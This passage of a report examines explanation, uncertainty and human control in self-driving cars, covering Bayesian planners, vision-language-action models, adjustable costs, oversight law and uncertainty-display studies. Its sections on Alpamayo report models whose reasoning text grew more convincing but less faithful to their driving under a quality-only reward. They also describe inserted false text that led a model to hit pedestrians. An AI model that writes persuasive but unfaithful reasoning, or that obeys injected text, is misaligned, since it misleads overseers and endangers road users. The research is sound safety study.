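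They present uncertainty as a complement to explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying that a distribution explains a decision. They also caution that showing people badly calibrated uncertainty estimates gives them false information.

Engineers often summarise a distribution over decisions by its entropy. A 70/30 split between two actions and a 30/70 split both have an entropy of 0.88 bits, so an investigator who had only the entropy could not tell which action the system preferred. Entropy may be enough for deferral, because a person then makes the decision, but it is not enough to explain a decision the system made.

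Bhatt and colleagues point to CLUE, a method that helps identify which parts of an input make a model uncertain. It searches for a similar input about which the model would be more certain, and the differences between the two suggest the cause. In the van example, it might show that the detector would be more certain without a shadow beside the rear wheel. An engineer could then judge whether the shadow is a sensible reason for doubt. This comes close to showing what would have changed the decision, but the car might do the same thing even if the detector were more certain. For example, it would still brake if the probability of a pedestrian fell from 0.02 to 0.01.

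### Models whose variables have names

A Bayesian network can explain the decision more fully. It consists of named variables, such as "person behind the van" and "person steps out", connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities showing how it depends on the variables that point to it. An engineer can use the network and the losses to list what went into the decision. Here the 0.02 is again the product of two estimates, which the table lists separately.

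| Item | Value | Value at which both actions would be equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a person behind the van | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability that such a person steps out | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Loss from a collision | 1,000 | 250 |
| Loss from braking | 5 | 20 |

The car braked because continuing had an expected loss of 20 (0.4 × 0.05 × 1,000), four times the loss from braking. The last column lists single changes that would have led it to choose differently. A reader couldn't calculate any of this from a score of 70% for braking alone.

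The planner IGP2 (Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning) applies similar reasoning to other drivers' goals. For each goal another vehicle might have, it compares the best route to that goal with the best route that includes what the vehicle has already done. If the vehicle has slowed down in a way that would make no sense for a driver going straight on, IGP2 treats that goal as less likely. It then chooses among its own possible manoeuvres by simulating them against the likely goals.

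Suppose 30% of vehicles turn left at a junction, and 80% of those turning slow down early, compared with 10% of those going straight on. When a vehicle slows early, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a left turn from 0.3 to 0.77. If it hadn't slowed, the probability would have fallen to 0.09. An engineer can therefore say that the car waited because the other vehicle slowed, and check this by recomputing the plan as if the vehicle hadn't slowed.

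Such an account is only as complete as the model. The 0.4 probability of a person behind the van would probably come from a neural network, and the Bayesian network cannot explain why it was 0.4 rather than 0.1. The Bayesian network also includes only the causes that its designers thought of. If it had the same gap as Uber's list of pedestrian goals, it would have given a clear explanation for the wrong prediction that the woman in Tempe would stay out of the car's lane. Still, an engineer reading a list of named goals might notice that one is missing.

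### Probabilities inside a black box

A Bayesian neural network offers much less, despite its name. Its weights have probabilities, but the weights don't stand for anything a person could name, and an average of many networks is no easier to understand than a single one. The controllers that Michelmore and colleagues tested averaged many sampled networks, which could produce a steering angle and a measure of disagreement but no reason for either.

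Engineers can build a system with named intermediate steps without making it output probabilities. Uber's test car used a single label for each object, and its record of labels and predicted paths helped the NTSB trace the failure to particular design choices. That record was a more useful explanation than "brake 5%, continue 95%" would have been. Including the probability of each label would have made it more useful still, by showing how close the system came to labelling the woman the car hit as a pedestrian.

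Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model …*, object that explaining individual modules does not make the whole system transparent. The Uber case partly supports them. The software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever her label changed. This happened between one step and the next, so investigators could not have learned it from the list of labels alone and also needed to know how the software worked. This is a reason to document the connections between modules, but it gives little reason to expect that a single large network would be easier to explain.

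### Choosing reasons from a list

Some driving models output reasons as well as actions. In *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles*, Ling, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested whether modelling uncertainty would improve both. They used BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images that people labelled with suitable actions (forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and with any of 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green". After removing faulty and duplicate images, they had 7,946 for training, 1,118 for tuning and 2,236 for testing.

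Ling and colleagues started from an existing model that finds objects in the image, selects the most relevant ones, and gives each action and reason its own probability. The action probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because going forward and turning left may both be acceptable. They changed the model to produce evidential outputs, which also indicate how much support each probability has. In a second round of training, they gave more weight to images on which the model had been wrong or uncertain, and let it select objects separately for each action.

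The table uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall. For explanations, precision is the share of the model's reasons that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct reasons that the model produced. The last column adds training on altered copies of the images.

| Measure | Original model | With uncertainty | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for actions | 0.665 | 0.707 | 0.727 |
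| F1 for explanations | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.603 |
| Precision of explanations | 71.2% | 65.7% | 60.6% |
| Recall of explanations | 40.6% | 61.3% | 67.3% |

The new model found many more of the correct reasons, but a larger share of the reasons it gave were wrong. A passenger might reasonably prefer the original model's fewer but more accurate reasons. The action scores call for some caution, because Ling and colleagues also report a precision of only about 24% for actions, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 score of 0.7.

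A reason counts as "correct" here if it matches the one a human labeller chose for the image. The model could give correct reasons by learning that labellers often choose "traffic light" when they choose "stop", even if something else in the image had made it favour stopping. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not test whether anyone understood the car better. It does show that uncertainty estimates can help engineers train a model to produce labels that better match the labellers' choices.

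Hosseini Azad and colleagues tested whether a model gets both the action and the reason right. Their model had a joint F1 score of 0.487 on a larger version of the same data, compared with 0.462 for an earlier system. In one image, it chose "turn right" but gave the reason "no lane on the right". The model scores the actions first and then feeds those scores into the component that chooses reasons, so the reason it gives cannot have led to the action. The F1 score for reasons was 0.607 when the researchers supplied the correct actions and 0.542 when they supplied predicted ones.

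In one example, the model assigned a probability of 48.5% to a correct reason, but the software left it out of the explanation because the cut-off was 50%. Displaying the probabilities would have let users see that reason.

### Driving models that write out their reasoning

Developers have recently turned to vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output text and a driving plan. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of the best-known examples. A language model reads the images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short passage connecting something in the scene to a decision, such as slowing down for a stop sign. A second component generates a trajectory of about six seconds from the internal representation of the images and the text. NVIDIA assembled 700,000 video segments with matching text to teach the model to write such passages.

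The format seems well suited to the passenger's questions, because a sentence can name the cause of an action in ordinary words. It also improved the model's driving. Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for a version that NVIDIA trained to output only trajectories.

Better driving does not show that the text is a true account of the decision. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 driving samples before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. The trajectories often improved even when an annotator judged that the text had stayed the same or become worse.

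NVIDIA found a related problem in a small version of Alpamayo-R1 with 0.5 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.62 for consistency between its text and its trajectory. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, as another AI model judged it, the quality grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell to 0.53. The text had become more convincing but a worse guide to what the car would do. Adding a reward for consistency raised consistency to 0.85. However, this reward came from simple rules that compare the stated manoeuvre with the trajectory, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the rules.

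NVIDIA launched Alpamayo 2 Super in June 2026, according to *Nvidia launches Alpamayo 2 Super for reasoning-based autonomous driving* (Awan, 2026). The model has 34 billion parameters and takes input from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA says its reasoning text gives insight into why the model made a decision, and can help developers find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. The model's technical introduction gives it a reasoning score of 0.433, against 0.414 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.502 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but gives no figure for how often the trajectory matches the reasoning text. The independent tests so far have used earlier models.

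### Does the text match the path?

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They first judged the text without looking at the trajectory. A third of the texts were unreliable, most often because they cited something that the images didn't support, such as a car "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Texts about keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but texts about changing lanes in only 16 of 42. In 26 of the 100 cases with reliable text, the trajectory didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. The text was therefore reliable and the trajectory matched it in 74 of the 150 cases. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so that share could be higher in ordinary driving.

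*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result for the same model. When its text stated a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA, another driving model, followed its stated direction in 187 of 202. But the test checks only where the trajectory ends, so it would miss a car that moves left around an obstacle and then returns to its lane. On a right-hand bend, even a car that keeps to the left of its lane ends up to the right. Yu and colleagues' hand-labelled figure is probably the better estimate for Alpamayo 1.5.

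A mismatch between the text and the trajectory can be a useful warning even when the text is a poor explanation. In the cases with reliable text, Yu and colleagues judged 27% of the mismatched trajectories unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. They built a monitor that measures the trajectory against the lanes on a map and uses a language model to judge whether the trajectory fits the text. The monitor detected most of the unsafe mismatches, but false alarms were common and it could not detect an unsafe trajectory that matched its text.

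### Does the text affect the path?

Text and trajectory can also agree because both respond to the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, notes that in some designs the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text. One practical reason to separate them is that writing long passages is too slow for real-time driving. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested models by removing parts of their training data. Removing the written reasoning barely changed the quality of their plans, while removing information about the car's motion and route made the plans much worse.

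In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) changed the text in a trained model, ORION, and left the images alone. In the CARLA simulator, ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. However, changing the text affected ORION's driving regardless of what the text meant. A text that had accompanied braking shortened its planned path by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

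Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of text. False text about a car ahead made it brake, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Nguyen and colleagues caution that this result probably overstates the effect, because the model had trained on real roads and may have relied more on text when the simulated images were unfamiliar.

Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on four models using recordings of real driving. They measured how much the path changed when they reversed the decision in the text, subtracted the change caused by merely rewording it, and compared the result with the change caused by blanking out the cameras.

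| Model | How often text and path agreed | Effect of reversing the stated decision, relative to blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | 74% to 100%, on speed (Nguyen and colleagues) | None detected |
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202, on left or right (Manalu and colleagues) | 8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 74 of 100, on the whole manoeuvre (Yu and colleagues) | 19% |

The agreement figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show that high agreement can coexist with little influence. For AutoVLA, deleting the text changed the path more than reversing its meaning did. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and 19% is not negligible. Reversing Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision moved the end of its path by about two metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

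Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object that the text had given as the reason for the manoeuvre, to test whether removing it would change the decision. The object no longer appeared in the text from the three models they tested, but the new path did not always match the new text. Foutter and colleagues tried to bring text and action closer together by rewarding text that fits the scene, the action and its own earlier steps. By their own measure, this improved faithfulness by 4% over a method that rewards only agreement between text and action. They acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks even if its text did not describe how the action was selected.

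Text that helps to produce an action explains it better than ORION's text does, but a mistake in the text can then become a mistake in the driving. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 while repeatedly inserting text that said the road was clear and told it to accelerate. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre in three of four, but still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the inserted text, it always stopped. The itemised decision at the van works the same way. If the detector wrongly gives a probability of 0.001 that someone is behind the van, the car will drive on, and the record will show that this estimate was the reason.

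## What can people change when beliefs and costs are kept apart?

The strongest argument that probabilistic systems give people more control is that people can make precise changes to the estimates and losses behind a decision. If a car's software stores its probabilities separately from its losses, a person who disagrees with a decision can change only the number they object to. They can correct a probability about the scene or the future, or change a loss or a risk limit. They can also remove an option or override the chosen action.

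### Four ways to change one turn

Firoz (2025) gives the example of a car turning right at a junction with oncoming vehicles in *Autonomous Driving is Hard*, a blog post for the University of York. In Britain the car has to cross their path, so its software must weigh a longer wait against the risk of a crash. A decision matrix lays out such a choice so that non-engineers can read it. The matrix below uses invented numbers and includes the option of creeping forward to get a better view.

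| Action | Oncoming car is far enough away (0.97) | Oncoming car is too close (0.03) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 0 | 500 | 15 |
| Creep forward | 2 | 30 | 2.84 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The car creeps forward because that has the lowest expected loss. Someone who can see that the oncoming car is stopping could lower the "too close" probability to 0.001, and the car would turn at once. A passenger in no hurry could halve the loss from waiting, and the car would wait. A city that doesn't want cars edging into the oncoming lane could remove creeping forward from the car's options, which would also make the car wait. And anyone with a brake pedal could stop the car without knowing what the matrix contains.

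These interventions take different amounts of time. Firoz divides driving decisions into strategic ones, such as choosing a route, which take minutes or hours; tactical ones, such as when to merge, which take seconds to minutes; and operational ones, such as braking, which take milliseconds to seconds. A passenger can set a cost before the journey, and someone might correct a belief while the car waits at a junction, but when a pedestrian is stepping out, there is only time to overrule the car.

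Engineers also have to decide how much weight the software should give a person's correction. In the parked van example, the car gave a probability of 0.4 that somebody was behind the van and 0.05 that such a person would step out. Suppose a remote worker checks the camera images and reports that nobody is there. If the software replaces the 0.4 with 0, the car drives on, even if the worker has overlooked a child. The software could instead treat the report as evidence. If the worker is right 95% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of someone stepping out from 0.02 to 0.0017, and the car drives on. If the worker is right only 80% of the time, the probability falls to 0.007 and the car still brakes. Treating the report as evidence protects against the worker's mistakes, but it also lets the software override the worker's correction.

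### What happens when braking costs twice as much

Suppose a passenger finds the car too cautious around parked vans and doubles the loss from braking from 5 to 10. The break-even probability rises from 0.005 to 0.01. The car still brakes at the original van, and the only change is that it now drives past vans with probabilities between 0.005 and 0.01, where it used to brake. Over a thousand vans with a probability of 0.008, the new setting avoids a thousand stops and leads to about eight collisions. The passenger may have changed the setting for comfort, but the change also halves the maximum number of stops the car will make to prevent one collision, from 200 to 100.

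An engineer can make the same adjustment in a system that passes on only point predictions by raising the detector's alarm threshold to 0.01, so storing the losses separately adds nothing for this one decision. A rule such as "pass parked vans at no more than 20 km/h" is also easier for a passenger or a regulator to understand than a matrix of losses.

Keeping costs separate from beliefs is more useful when the same costs guide many decisions. If an engineer raises the cost assigned to a collision, the car becomes more cautious around vans, junctions and crossings all at once. In a system built from thresholds, she would have to find and reset each threshold.

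However, changing a shared cost can have effects that the person did not intend. Suppose a passenger who complained about parked vans chose a setting that doubled every loss from slowing or stopping. The setting would also change how the car responds to the pedestrian waiting at the kerb in the earlier example. The car would begin to ease off for her only when the probability of her crossing exceeded about 0.006, instead of 0.003. To use the control well, the passenger would need to see how the car's behaviour would change in a range of situations before accepting the new setting.

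### Systems without separate beliefs and costs

An end-to-end planner can output probabilities and still have no separate costs to adjust. VADv2's trajectory scores, for example, come mainly from imitation, and none of them measures how bad a collision would be. Engineers could raise the score of every trajectory that brakes, but the car would then brake more on empty roads too. They would probably have to retrain the planner to change how it trades delay against danger.

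People could still reject trajectories that break a rule, and a driver could still press the brake. Neither intervention requires probabilities or costs, so both work with almost any planner whose proposed path other software can check. The argument for probabilistic systems therefore depends on how useful it is to correct beliefs and change costs.

Even a system with separate numbers may lose that advantage because of how engineers train it. Normally they train a predictor to be accurate and add the losses afterwards. In decision-focused learning, they train it to produce predictions that lead to good decisions under particular losses. A well-known version, called "Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'", comes from the operations researchers Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas. Applied to the van, it would score a predicted probability p̂ by its regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best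 action in hindsight:

$$\text{regret}(\hat p, y) = L(a^*(\hat p), y) - \min_a L(a, y)$$

Here y is what happened, and a\*(p̂) is the action that the prediction led to. Braking when nobody steps out has a regret of 5, and continuing when somebody does has a regret of 995. This approach is attractive because no predictor is accurate everywhere, and regret penalises only the errors that lead to worse decisions. At the van, the car brakes whether it predicts 0.3 or 0.6, but it brakes at 0.006 and continues at 0.004.

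For the same reason, the predictions may be poor estimates of the true probabilities. Every prediction above 0.005 makes the car brake, so all of them have the same regret. A predictor could output 0.006 for a van when the true probability is 0.02 without increasing its regret. But that stored prediction is reliable only for the original loss from braking. If a passenger doubles that loss and changes nothing else, the break-even probability becomes 0.01 and the car drives on, with a true expected loss of 20 instead of the 10 from braking.

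A flexible predictor with enough data may still learn the true probabilities this way, although it doesn't need them to minimize regret for one set of losses. Engineers could also train it on many sets of losses. Each set has its own break-even point, so an inaccurate probability that did no harm under one set would lead to bad decisions under another. This would bring the predictions closer to the true probabilities but give up some of the benefit of concentrating on a single decision.

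### Who sets the costs?

Braking delays the passenger, while a collision mostly harms the pedestrian, so a passenger who controlled the whole loss function could put other people at risk to save time. A company has mixed incentives, since cautious taxis complete fewer trips but a serious crash can be ruinous. Regulators can represent people outside the car, but they cannot anticipate every situation in which the loss function will apply. As a compromise, regulators could limit the risk of a collision and let passengers choose among driving styles within that limit.

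In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) give passengers a limited choice of this kind in simulation. A language model converts a spoken request into one of three commands: fast, comfort or stop. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one policy for fast driving and another for comfort, and both obey the stop command. Driving at the speed limit earns up to 3 points per step in fast mode and 1.5 in comfort mode. Comfort mode also penalizes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Both modes have the same penalties for hitting something, speeding and running a red light.

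The passenger's preference can still affect safety when the collision penalty is fixed. If the reward for speed rises and the penalty stays the same, some small risks become worth taking, just as they did when the loss from braking doubled in the van example. Braoui and colleagues made the collision penalty large enough to dominate the other goals, which should keep this effect small. They chose some of the other values by trial and error, and the passenger can only choose between the resulting driving styles.

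The car doesn't always do what the passenger asks. For example, it stops at a red light even if the passenger asks it to drive fast as it approaches. A second language model checks for conflicts between the request and the car's action, and a third writes an explanation. The researchers found the system most effective when safety constraints delayed or overrode a request. In this simple test, the road had one lane in each direction and the car controlled only its speed.

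The policies choose actions using traffic information from the simulator, such as the distance to the car in front, without explicitly forecasting several possible futures. Passengers can therefore have some influence over the costs without a predictive distribution. But the costs are built into the policies during training, so a passenger who wants a setting between fast and comfort would need a policy that the developers have not trained. A planner that stores its losses separately could offer any such setting without retraining, provided its probabilities were accurate enough to use with the new losses.

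### What meaningful human control adds

People may be able to intervene in a system and still lack useful control over it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons. Tracing means that responsibility for what the system does leads back to at least one person who understands both its capabilities and their own responsibility for it. Suryana (2026) applies these conditions to the design and testing of cars in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology.

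Tracking concerns what the car does when nobody intervenes. If parents and residents want cars to slow down outside a school, a car that does so is responding to their reasons, even though none of them touched a control. If the car speeds past until a passenger presses "stop", it is not responding to those reasons, even if the button works well.

Tracing concerns whether the people with power over the car are in a position to use that power properly. The Uber operator in Tempe had a brake pedal but wasn't watching the road. An investigation based on tracing would look at her managers and the software's designers as well as her.

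*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar account of human oversight of AI in general, in which an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job well. Storing beliefs and costs separately can help with the means and the knowledge, but it doesn't help if the operator is tired or doesn't care.

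Their own workshops suggest that access to every decision isn't enough either. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers marked by an AI system, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases. A driver watching a stream of probabilities would have even less time to check each one.

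Suryana's findings also raise a problem for adjustable costs. In interviews, experts on automated vehicles described human reasons that overlap and depend on context, and he concludes that these reasons don't work as "isolated cost terms". One of his cases is a car overtaking a cyclist. Suppose the car must cross a solid centre line to pass. Most people might object if it crossed after five seconds, but accept it after a minute with a queue behind, unless the cyclist seemed uncomfortable or was about to turn. An engineer could write a loss function that depends on all these details, but a passenger could no longer adjust it by changing one number.

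Suryana's solution still keeps human values separate from the car's motion-control software. A supervisory layer works alongside an existing planner and evaluates possible trajectories against the reasons of the people involved, such as the passenger and the cyclist. Engineers can therefore change how the car weighs those reasons without designing a new controller. Suryana also argues that tracking has to cover every component, from perception to control. The Tempe crash supports this argument, because changing the costs would not have made Uber's software predict that the pedestrian would cross when crossing was not among the goals it considered for her.

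Tracing is harder to test than tracking. In Suryana's driving-simulator experiments, behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking, but he concludes that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. A car company could log every probability and loss, and who last changed each one. The log would help investigators find the person responsible for a setting, but they would have to ask that person whether he or she had understood its effects.

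Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that developers can use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system seem safe without showing that the human has any effect on it. They recommend asking what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether intervening makes a difference. For example, a slider that moved the break-even probability from 0.005 to 0.0051 would involve the passenger in the car's decisions but almost never change them.

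### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, they must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Wilson and colleagues argue that the legal meaning of effective oversight is not yet clear. Neither article requires developers to store beliefs and costs separately or let people adjust them.

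Neither article applies yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products.

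The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, so Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to self-driving cars, even after the 2028 date. The European Commission must, however, take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EU rules for approving automated driving systems already require manufacturers to document that a system poses no unreasonable safety risk to vehicle occupants or other road users.

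United Nations bodies have also prepared two sets of rules for automated driving, with closely matching technical requirements. The EU and countries including the United States, China and Japan voted for the first, a Global Technical Regulation, on 24 June 2026, according to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Each country decides whether and how to put this template into national law. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, will bind the countries that apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted the framework, but Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

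The UN rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must also maintain a safety management system, monitor their cars in use and report significant safety events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft technical regulation did not set a single performance figure for all systems. Companies therefore still choose the losses and collision limits in their planners, but the resulting driving must meet the general standard.

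The UN rules treat human intervention as both a safeguard and a possible danger. One example of protection against misuse, from Inside Global Tech, is disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC, a road safety organisation, proposed clarifying what should happen when a user asks to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the car would have to respond to the request, but a system that relies on a person as a backup would begin the handover only if it could assess that person as available to drive. It would then give up control gradually, and could take full control again if the person drove unsafely. If adopted, the proposals would protect a drowsy user who grabbed the wheel, but they would also make a person's power to overrule the car depend partly on the car's assessment of that person.

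None of these laws appears to require a car to report its uncertainty. Articles 13 and 14 do not require a probability for each output, and the accuracy figures in a system's instructions describe its overall performance, so a system that makes only point predictions could comply. Inside Global Tech and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) list the main provisions of the UN rules, and neither list includes a duty to display or record probabilities. A manufacturer could offer well-calibrated probabilities as evidence in its safety case, but it could also rely on simulations and road tests.

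Requirements for end-to-end systems may become more specific. In another October paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns that outsiders can see little of how these systems reach decisions, which makes it hard to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the UN working group identify the main problems, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then draft amendments.

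## Do people decide better when a model shows its uncertainty?

Even if the law made companies display their models' probabilities, people might not make better decisions with them. Researchers have tested this mostly outside driving, with tasks such as catching a bus or naming the object in a blurred photograph, where mistakes do little harm and hundreds of people can take part.

The answer depends on what the researchers measure. Most measure accuracy, meaning how often the person's final decision is correct. Some look at reliance, which is appropriate when the person follows the model where it is right and ignores it where it is wrong. The measure closest to human control is the rate of correct overrides, the share of the model's mistakes that the person puts right. When a model gives a single answer, these measures are connected:

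$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{person with model}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{model}} = P(\text{correct override}) - P(\text{harmful override})$$

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a person using a model is exercising any control. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Someone who accepts every answer scores 80. Someone who corrects eight of the model's 20 mistakes but replaces eight of its correct answers with wrong ones also scores 80.

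### When to leave for the bus

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest comparison with point predictions. In the study, 408 people recruited online each made up to 40 decisions about when to walk to a bus stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 per minute waiting at the stop. If they missed the bus, they had to take a later one. The coins counted towards a cash bonus.

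Each person used one of ten versions of a phone app. The control version gave only the most likely arrival time. Others added a range of times, a curve or a sentence with a single probability. The most successful version showed a quantile dotplot, which stacks 50 dots along a timeline, each standing for a 2% chance. If three dots lie to the left of the time when someone plans to reach the stop, that person has a 6% chance of missing the bus.

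Fernandes and colleagues scored each decision by its expected payoff as a share of the best possible one, so a sensible choice was not penalised for bad luck. By the last trial, people with the 50-dot display scored 97%, five percentage points more than the control group (95% interval: two to eight points). The display therefore removed more than half of the control group's shortfall. Decisions also became more consistent, and people improved with practice.

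People who read a sentence based on an 85% probability did little better than the control group, although sentences based on 60% or 99% worked nearly as well as a plot with 20 dots. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a single stated probability is too inflexible, because someone going to an important meeting needs a larger safety margin than someone going to a casual lunch. The detector in the van example had the same weakness because its alarm threshold was fixed at 0.005.

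The experiment favoured probabilities in two ways. The software drew each bus's arrival from the same distribution that the app displayed, so the probabilities were correct by design. Participants also had no information about the bus that the app lacked, so they had no reason to overrule it.

### Sets instead of single answers

Many decisions involve choosing a label, such as a diagnosis, instead of a time. For these, a model can show its uncertainty by giving a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 450 people each did one of three tasks. A third of the participants had no help, a third always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a prediction set that was larger when the model was less certain. The researchers matched the fixed lists and the sets so that both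 contained the right answer about equally often.

The table gives the benefit of the sets as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Task | Model's first choice correct | Average set size | Benefit over no help | Benefit over a list of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object seen for 0.22 seconds | 83.3% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
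| Identify the emotion in an online comment | 67.2% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classify a name in a sentence | 91.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists of three. The sets helped most when they contained one answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the task with a less efficient method, whose sets averaged 2.8 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

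A set with one answer looks much like a point prediction, and the trial had no group that saw only the model's first choice. The trial therefore shows that a list of varying length is better than a list of fixed length, but not that either is better than a single best guess. On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice alone was more accurate than the people who had the sets, by eight points in the case of emotions. The researchers had deliberately hidden the model's ranking, so participants could not see which answer it ranked as most likely. The display thus left out some information from the model, much as a driving system can lose information between perception and planning.

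### Easy, hard and unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included a group that saw only the model's first choice. The other groups saw no prediction, the model's ten most likely answers, or a prediction set. Each of the 599 participants labelled 16 photographs, using a search tool to choose from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the photographs had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, which made them unlike the images the model was trained on.

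| Share of labels correct | No help | First choice | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard, uncorrupted; sets of about 8 | – | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Easy, corrupted | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, corrupted; sets of about 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, corrupted; sets of about 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Overall, accuracy was only three points higher with the sets than with the first choice, because losses on easy photographs partly offset gains on hard ones. When the model's first choice is nearly always right, a longer list mostly adds wrong answers. On hard, uncorrupted photographs, accuracy with the sets was 74% when they contained about eight labels, but 53% when they contained about 52.

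The sets helped people with hard, corrupted photographs because they grew to include more labels. They still contained the right label for 90% of the images, while the lists of ten contained it for 60% of one group of images and 20% of the other. But where the sets reached about 91 labels, people did just as well with no help. The benefit also depended on the sets keeping most of their coverage, which Zhang and colleagues say they tended to do under this kind of corruption. Long and colleagues found that coverage was less robust for turning vehicles.

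In this experiment, both the first choice and the ten answers came with confidence scores, so it compared different ways of showing uncertainty. Of the experiments described here, only the bus study directly compared a display of uncertainty with a point prediction alone.

### What the person knows and the model does not

In all these tasks, the model and the person had roughly the same information. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the case for showing people calibrated probabilities often assumes this. If the assumption holds, a calibrated probability gives people all the information they need for the decision, and it may be best to let the model decide. Hullman and colleagues cite reviews of clinical judgement in which statistical models outperformed human experts on average when both judged the same kind of cases.

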